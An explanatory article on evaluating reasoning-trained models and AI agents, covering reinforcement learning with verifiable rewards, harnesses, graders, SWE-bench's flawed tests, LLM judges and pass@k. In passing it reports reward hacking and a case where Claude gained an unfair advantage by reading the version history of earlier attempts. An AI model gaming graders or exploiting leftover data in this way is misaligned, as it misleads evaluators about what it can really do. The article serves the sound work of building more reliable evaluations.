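# How Reasoning Models and AI Agents Are Evaluated

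## What is tested, and how a test run works

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks under known conditions and scoring the results. For years the systems were language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an evaluation looked much like a school exam, with a list of questions, one reply to each, and an answer key. Two developments have changed that. Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and these are called reasoning-trained models. Developers also connect models to software that lets the models run commands, edit files or search the web, for as many steps as the task takes. A model that works this way is called an agent. Most of the leading systems of late 2026 are both reasoning-trained models and agents.

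Companies quote evaluation scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments rely on them, but the methods are relatively new. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

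### Training a model to reason

A language model can work through a problem in text before giving its answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then forced each line to fit that answer. A reasoning model went through the lines one by one, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on a coffee bean.

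Users could already get older models to produce such working by asking for it. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to do this. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the change to large-scale reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its output. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing. Its performance improved with more of this training and with more computation at the time of answering. OpenAI did not publish the detailed training method, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users.

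A recipe became public within months. In *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which outputs people will prefer. The Tulu researchers replaced that network with a verification function $v(x, y)$, an ordinary program that takes the prompt $x$ and the output $y$ and returns a score. Training then pushes up the average value of

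$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where the KL term measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has drifted from a reference version of itself, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a complete training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step starts with 32 questions whose answers a program can check. For every question the current model writes 16 solutions, with some randomness so that they differ. The program then checks them all. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the correct one; for a programming problem it runs the code against prepared test cases. (A further reward goes to outputs that keep the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.) Next comes a comparison within the group of 16. If $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, its "advantage" is

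$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and the training algorithm changes the model so that solutions with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each correct solution then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one solution were correct, its advantage would be nearly 4, so rare successes get more weight. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing, so the method needs problems that the model solves some of the time.

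No part of this loop evaluates the reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately left it unconstrained, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. Solutions still grew steadily longer during training, up to thousands of tokens, and came to include checks and fresh starts. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance. It also trained R1 on general requests. No program can check the answers to these, so reward models scored them. DeepSeek used those reward models only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets credit from the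 grader without doing the intended task.

The approach spread quickly, and by the first update to the 2025 edition of the safety report, all major general-purpose models went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They saw the clearest advances in domains where answers are easy to verify. This is roughly what one would expect, since a training question with an automatic check is already a small test. Testing and training now share vocabulary too. Harbor's *Core Concepts*, part of the documentation for a software framework that runs agent tests, defines a trial as "a rollout that produces a reward", using two terms common in model training.

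### From model to agent

A model on its own only produces text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding software is also called a harness.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what the harness does at each turn. The harness assembles a prompt from the task description, general instructions, a list of the available tools and the record of the run so far. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the prompt is its only source of information about earlier ones. When the model replies, the harness checks whether the reply is a final answer, a request to use a tool, or a garbled string. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool,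 adds the result to the record and starts the loop again. The harness also shortens the record when it grows too long, and controls how tool errors are reported to the model and whether to retry.

Developers now apply reinforcement learning to entire agent runs as well as to single answers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that training on entire runs is harder because rewards are sparse and difficult to verify turn by turn. When the only reward comes at the end of a long run, it is hard to tell which actions led to it, and training can stall or collapse.

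Studies disagree about whether an agent's success depends more on the model or the harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more. But a statistical analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that across many benchmarks, the choice of model moved scores about five times as far as the choice of harness. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Zhang and colleagues exclude comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the others. The Harbor analysis also gives each harness one average effect across all models, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another would have an average effect near zero. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, shows that the better harness can depend on the model. It compared four models under the same two harnesses, and neither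 harness was better for all four. Testing each model in its own developer's harness doesn't ensure a fair comparison either, since *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that those pairings were sometimes the best available and sometimes not.

An agent's score measures a model running in a particular harness at particular settings, such as how long it may reason. Attributing the score to the model alone means guessing how the harness and settings affected it.

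### The six parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has a task, an environment the system works in, a harness, a budget that limits the attempt, a grader that decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a rule for combining many such decisions into one number. Organisations divide these up differently. Harbor uses "task" to mean the instruction, the environment and the test script together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which is the software around the model, from the "evaluation harness", which is the infrastructure that hands out tasks and collects grades.

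Anthropic's guide also contains a made-up bug that is easy to follow through all six parts: a program lets a visitor log in when the password field is empty. The format can come from *SWE-bench*, a real benchmark of software repair that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

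In this format, the agent working on the login bug receives the text of the report and the codebase as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the original repair or the tests that came with it. Reports average 195 words, and codebases average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

The environment is typically a container, an isolated software setup that includes the project and everything it needs. Each attempt should start in a clean container. In Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the version history of earlier attempts.

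The harness determines how the model gets access to the code. The original 2023 experiments used no agent. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant to the report and pasted in as many as would fit, and the model wrote its repair in one go. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the cases, where even an excellent programmer would have had to guess. A harness with a command line lets the model search the code itself. On the login bug, the model might find the code that checks passwords, open the file, and write a short script that logs in with an empty password. After the login succeeds, it might edit the check, run the script again, run the project's existing tests, and stop.

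Testers can set the budget in a few lines of a settings file. In Harbor, the file sets how many seconds the agent and the grader each get, along with limits on processors, memory and storage. A sample file in Harbor's documentation allows the agent 120 seconds on one processor. Testers may also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read or produce in one run. A run ends when it exhausts its budget, whatever state the code is in.

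The grader then receives the agent's work as a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests are those that failed before the original repair and passed after it. For the login bug, one would submit an empty password and another a missing value, and both would check that the login is refused. Other tests check that existing features still work, for example that a user with the right password can log in. SWE-bench has a median of 51 of these additional tests per task. The attempt fails if any test fails, so a patch that fixes the login but breaks another tested feature gets no credit.

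SWE-bench's published score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Each task counts equally, whatever its difficulty, so one repaired login would raise the score by about 0.04 of a percentage point. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers often run each task several times. They must then choose whether to report the average success rate, the share of tasks with at least one success, or the share in which every attempt succeeded. The result goes into a table beside the model's name, but Zhang and colleagues complain that these tables usually omit the harness.

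### One answer or many steps

A set of exam questions has the same six parts, but some of them are minimal. There is practically no environment, and the harness only has to deliver the question and collect the reply. The testers choose in advance everything the model sees, whereas an agent's actions determine much of what it sees next. An agent that opens the wrong file, for example, goes on to read the wrong code.

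An error can therefore do more damage in a multi-step task than on a question set, where it affects only one question. If a task has $n$ steps that must all go right, and each does so independently with probability $p$, the chance of success is $p^n$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, about 90%. An improvement that would hardly show on a question set can turn a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This is one reason evaluators measure an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate.

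Real runs can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Agents can recover from many errors, because a failing test or an error message gives them a chance to try again. Other errors lead to more errors. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how one incorrect retrieval can make an agent invoke the wrong skill at the next step and throw off its later decisions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines "self-conditioning", in which earlier errors in the record make further errors more likely. The researchers manually reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These shares are rough because, as the researchers caution, judging whether a step in such a task was correct is subjective. The harness also affects how errors spread, since the agent keeps building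 on bad information until a correction reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring "control lag", the number of steps between when the harness detects a fault and when a correction reaches the model.

On a question set, a reply succeeds if it matches the answer key. An agent's task is to change something, so its closing message is weaker evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

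### Saturation and contamination

Question sets and agent benchmarks both become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to its ceiling to be told apart. If their scores are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this stagnation instead. The ceiling can be below 100%, since some tasks may be faulty and impossible to pass.

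Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, so a correct answer may come from memory. SWE-bench has this risk because its bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues noted that new issues can continually be collected with the same procedure used to build the benchmark, including issues that arose after a model's training ended.

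## How a run is graded, and how grades go wrong

A grader can pass an attempt that failed, which makes scores too high, or fail an attempt that succeeded, which makes them too low. If a benchmark has many errors of both kinds, its average may look reasonable even though the wrong attempts get the credit. The cheapest graders check very little of what the system did, and those that check more are more expensive and less consistent.

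### Answers, tests and final states

The simplest grader compares the system's final answer with a stored correct one and returns pass or fail. Once someone has written the answer key, grading each further run takes almost no work. If the program requires an exact match, it fails a model that writes "one half" where the key has "0.5". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. A looser program checks only whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply, so it can pass wrong replies. In an example from *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), the question asks for the capital of France, and the program accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" because the reply contains "Paris". A model can also pass by listing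 every possible answer.

For software, the grader usually runs the code. Unit tests check individual functions, end-to-end tests simulate a user's whole session, and fuzz tests feed in many generated inputs and compare the results with those of a trusted program. (A proof checker does a similar job for formally written mathematics.) Writing tests takes much more work than running them, and a test covers only the cases its author thought of. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips, used random numbers as inputs but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues found that this limited testing overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

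If the agent's job is to change something, such as a booking or a file, the grader can compare the final state of the environment with a stored correct state, so the agent's own account of what it did doesn't matter. Testers have to build the environment and list every acceptable end state, and they should also check the things that were supposed to stay the same. State checks can score agents too high. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, one type of attack makes a database pause, and the grader detected it by looking for the SLEEP command in the database's log. The command could appear there without running, which inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. Scores can also come out too low. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites for some tasks, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's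 score there by 28 points.

### Rubrics, comparisons and human experts

To grade open-ended work that can't be tested by running it, such as a legal memo, evaluators write a list of requirements called a rubric. They give it to an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) along with the agent's output and sometimes the record of the whole run. The judge returns a verdict on each requirement or a score on a scale. Every task needs its own rubric, preferably written by an expert, and every grading requires at least one call to a model.

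LLM judges make some basic mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge missed that 45 + 8 is not 63, according to Daniel Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. It also accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Judges may also favour longer or more structured answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many models as judges of research and coding tasks and found substantial noise in their verdicts on individual requirements. Weaker judges were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Checking several requirements in one call saved money but reduced accuracy. A majority vote over several verdicts helped, with diminishing returns.

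A judge, human or machine, can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. With enough comparisons, a statistical model can turn the choices into ratings. In the common Bradley–Terry model, system $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$ and beats system $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

so a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time. Pairwise comparison needs no answer key, but it cannot show whether either output is any good. A system can earn a high rating by being less bad than its rivals. The choices are noisy as well: Caban cites agreement of 72–77% among the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, where coin flips would agree half the time.

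Human experts can consider anything that matters about a piece of work, even if it isn't in a rubric. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, several reviewers graded the same solutions blind. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 raw points on average, a gap of several grade points. Caban describes a worse case, in which three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health and agreed less than chance would predict. More psychiatrists might not have helped, since the trouble may be that nobody had defined a good response precisely enough.

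### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, grades each patch with hidden tests from the real project. Most of these tests check that existing features still work. In 60% of the tasks, only one test checks the repair itself, according to Jimenez and colleagues.

The original SWE-bench often failed correct solutions. Some tests were too specific, some task descriptions left out information that the tests depended on, and some tests could fail because of how the computer was set up. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers judging each task independently. OpenAI kept 500 of them and released these as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major model release.

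Verified still passed some incorrect patches. One task was to make Django, a framework for building websites, pass a database password through an environment variable, a setting that programs can read from the system. Such settings must be text, so the accepted change first converts the password to text. But the accompanying test uses only the password "secret", which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 agent patches that passed without the conversion.

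Yu and colleagues looked for gaps like this throughout Verified. A language model wrote extra tests for code that the fix affected but existing tests never ran. It also wrote "mutants", subtly altered versions of the correct fix that still passed the original tests. Three models then voted on whether each mutant behaved differently from the correct fix, and if a wrong one still passed the tests, the researchers added a test to catch it. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), rejected 92 of 584 passing patches on Verified (15.7%).

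Some of the added tests may be unfair. In Yu and colleagues' summary of the Django example, the issue is a request for the switch to an environment variable, with no mention of passwords that aren't text. A strict reviewer would still want them converted to text, but an agent working from the issue alone might reasonably leave that out. The 20% figure therefore depends partly on how much an agent should infer.

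Verified also kept failing correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that demanded one particular implementation. In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A further 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the description. One of these came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The agent sees the description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

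These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The flawed tasks among them number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Contamination made matters worse. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. A model that remembers the original fix also knows the unstated name that a test requires, so a flawed test can reward memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. (Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, now labels Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.)

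The recommendation lasted until July. By then the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents re-examined them, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 of the flagged tasks broken. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if its tests check too little, which was one of the flaws found.

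### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A project may not want a patch even if it passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; a PR is a pull request) measured how often this happens. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

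In the raw results, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed. But they accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI patches. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7.

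Some of the rejections were about style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were for patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real failures. The gap to the benchmark score also seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but METR calls this weak evidence. The trend shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when only models that were the best available at their release are included.

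The conditions put the AI patches at some disadvantage. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they usually rely on. METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and it tested none of the models released in 2026.

In METR's study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found flaws in more than half of the tasks it audited, but it had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests should be most common. As models improve, they solve the sound tasks, so a growing share of the remaining failures comes from broken ones.

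Some newer benchmarks apply the maintainers' standard directly. The AI company Cognition published one in June 2026, with criteria from senior open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset, according to *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax.

### Valid tasks and valid outcomes

Zhu and colleagues sort problems like these into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at a task exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the grader passes every successful attempt and no others. The missing check in the Django task is a failure of outcome validity. A website that goes offline halfway through a test breaks task validity, because even a capable agent can't finish.

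Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 30 questions about task validity and outcome validity, and 13 about reporting. Some are practical, such as whether testers clear leftover data between runs, or whether a program exists that can solve every task automatically. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

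The best-known case is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader checked that the database had not changed, so an agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks. They made up 38% of the airline section, so doing nothing scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which got 35%.

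The example fits both of the checklist's categories, and Zhu and colleagues list it under task validity in one place and under outcome checks in another. An agent could pass without knowing any airline rules, and the grader could not distinguish a refusal from inaction. One question in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is whether a benchmark reports the score of an agent that does nothing. Running such an agent takes very little effort and would have exposed the problem immediately. The researchers have since released a fix, according to the code page of UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*.

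Benchmark builders have begun to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published scientific models, goes through it in an appendix. In this benchmark, a separate agent computes each score on data that the tested agent never sees. The main gap listed in the appendix is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

Caban, writing in August 2026, argues that errors in different parts of an evaluation multiply. The proposed limit on an evaluation's overall validity is

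$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

where $V_1$ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, $V_2$ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and $V_3$ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. If the three are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42, although no single part looks terrible.

Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and its result is hard to take literally. The formula assumes that the parts fail independently, and it multiplies three different kinds of quantity, so it isn't clear what the product measures. The inputs are also uncertain. The value for SWE-bench relies on a claim that better tests changed 41% of the Verified leaderboard, while Zhu and colleagues put the share of incorrect positions among the top 50 at 24%. Caban does not calculate the full product for any real benchmark, because none of those examined had a usable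 value for the grader.

Caban also makes a point that holds up without the formula. A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong every time. The "Paris" program and the Django test are both examples. The Django test would pass the same 25 patches however often anyone ran it. Repeating the grading can't reveal such an error, so someone has to compare the verdicts with independent judgments, as METR did with those of the maintainers.

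### How far LLM judges agree with people

For LLM judges, the usual independent judgment is a person's. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead here. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of attempts at random. They will agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) without looking at the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two graders agreed 85% of the time, their kappa would be only 0.17. For scores on a scale, researchers often report the Pearson correlation $r$, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores constant differences, so a judge that adds two points to every score can still have a correlation of 1.

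Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover different types of failure, so the share for the whole field could be lower.

Several benchmarks from 2026 did check their judges. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), *LexRubric* (2026) and BenGER cover legal work, *SLR-Eval* (2026) covers the design of software specifications, and *SecRespond* (2026) covers responses to computer break-ins. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) checks which subgoals an agent reached while dealing with a user, and *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) grades simulated consulting interviews.

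| Benchmark | What people graded | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric* | Answers from six models on 50 legal tasks | 79%, κ = 0.59 |
| *BenGER* | Solutions to German legal problems | r = 0.76, κ = 0.60 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 341 rubric items | κ = 0.71 to 0.73 |
| *SLR-Eval* | 852 rubric items | κ = 0.74 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Subgoals reached by agents | κ = 0.84 to 0.92 |
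| *SecRespond* | 60 checkpoints, ten runs each | r = 0.96, weighted κ = 0.94 |
| Yang and colleagues, first audit | 20 consulting cases | r = 0.71 |
| Yang and colleagues, larger check | 500 interview transcripts | r = 0.89 |

People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so a kappa of 0.7 may be about as good as a judge can get. In *SLR-Eval*, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, almost the same as the judge's kappa with them. In *Legal Research Bench*, individual attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with the majority of attorneys, slightly lower than the kappas of all three judges.

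In the first audit by Yang and colleagues, the human graders' scores were 8.5% lower than the judge's on average, and the difference was largest for quantitative reasoning and communication. A correlation between human and judge scores can miss this kind of gap, so the judge could be useful for ranking agents and still make all of them look better than they are. In the larger check, three people graded every transcript, and 85% of scores were within one point of each other.

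Agreement tends to be higher when the rubric leaves less room for interpretation. SecRespond and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* both break the work into specific steps, although the second counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which raises its figures. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. When they rated answer quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. This fell to 58% and 66% when they rated the same items on two more subjective rubrics. Judges can also agree with one another more than they agree with people, so a panel of models may be unanimous because the models share a bias.

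*BenGER* reports that its judge passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on human-written solutions but failed it on model-written ones. The judge's correlation with human reviewers on the correctness of the result was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones. Since AI evaluations mostly grade model-written work, validating a judge on human writing may make it look more reliable than it is.

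### All-or-nothing scoring

An average over a rubric can hide a serious failure. If an agent meets nine requirements out of ten, it gets 90%, even if the tenth was not to delete the customer's records. One remedy is to give credit only when the agent meets every requirement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, scored 842 professional tasks both ways. With $r_i = 1$ when the agent meets requirement $i$ and 0 otherwise, the two scores for a task with $k$ requirements are

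$$S^{\text{loose}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad\qquad S^{\text{strict}} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The eight agents met 70.0% to 85.7% of individual requirements, but met every requirement on only 12.6% to 40.9% of tasks. Much of the difference comes from multiplying probabilities. An agent with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of ten requirements will meet all ten about 20% of the time. The stricter score, which counts only tasks with every requirement met, is closer to what a customer cares about if any missed requirement means a person has to fix the work.

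Strict scoring throws away information, though. An agent that misses one requirement gets the same zero as one that misses them all, so real progress may not show up for a long time. Strict scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the requirements an agent has met, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer on a ten-item rubric will pass only 60% of the time. *Legal Research Bench* uses all-or-nothing scoring and chose its judge partly because its wrong passes and wrong fails were nearly balanced. The judge's final verdicts matched the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of answers, close to the 87.9% for individual attorneys, so the errors did not compound badly in this case.

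Blocking checks are a compromise between all-or-nothing grading and partial credit. Evaluators mark a few requirements as essential, such as leaving the customer's records alone, and an attempt that misses any of them fails outright. The remaining requirements earn partial credit. A mistake in choosing or writing an essential requirement can make the whole grade wrong. In SWE-bench every test is a blocking check, so a single unstated function name in the pylint task was enough to fail a working solution.

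## How thinking time, repeated attempts and the harness change a score

Even with a perfect grader, a model's score depends on how it is run. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, changed only how much the model reasoned and which harness it used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of each run.

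| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

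### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Reasoning effort is a setting that developers offer with their models. At a higher level, the model tends to write more reasoning before it replies or acts. Unlike a token budget, the setting does not put a hard limit on how much the model writes.

A low limit on output length can make a model look worse at mathematics than it is. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, lowered this limit for three small models, and accuracy fell because it cut responses off too early. Even when the limit was about 32,000 tokens, responses that came close to it were almost always wrong.

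Accuracy usually rises steeply with compute at first, then levels off. In the Standard harness, Astra gained 21 points going from low to medium effort, then 16, 5 and 3 points with the next three increases in effort. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which joins each model's results at different effort levels with a line, describes this levelling off as typical.

Gains from longer thinking shrink partly because no score can go above 100%, or above a lower ceiling if some tasks are broken. The tasks that need only a little more thought are also solved first. The rest may depend on a fact the model doesn't know, or the model may have misread the question at the start, in which case longer reasoning only builds on the mistake. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well within the length limit. The extra length may not have caused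 the errors, because harder questions also get longer responses.

More reasoning effort can also lower a score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. More effort does not always cost more, either. The run at maximum effort cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning, probably because a model that plans each move more carefully needs fewer moves.

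Some benchmarks routinely publish these figures. CursorBench, a coding benchmark from the company Cursor, lists most models once per effort level, with the average cost, tokens and steps per task, according to Epoch AI.

### Several attempts at the same question

Testers can also spend compute on repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. To estimate pass@k for a question, testers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

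$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a question and 7 succeed. Pass@1 is 0.70. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the attempts, only one contains no success, so pass@3 is $1 - 1/120 = 0.992$. Treating 0.70 as the true success rate would instead give $1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$. Over many repetitions of the experiment, this second method gives estimates that are too low on average, but the first does not.

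Pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Without one, a common method is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer. In the same example, at least two of the three chosen attempts are correct in 98 of the 120 cases, so a vote of three succeeds about 82% of the time. Now suppose that only 3 of the 10 attempts succeed, and that the other seven all give the same wrong answer. Pass@3 is still 0.71, but a majority vote succeeds only 18% of the time, which is worse than the 30% for a single attempt. Voting strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. (A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed.)

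### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards clearly raises a model's pass@1. Researchers have used pass@k to debate whether the trained model has learned to solve new problems or just solves more reliably the ones it could already solve occasionally.

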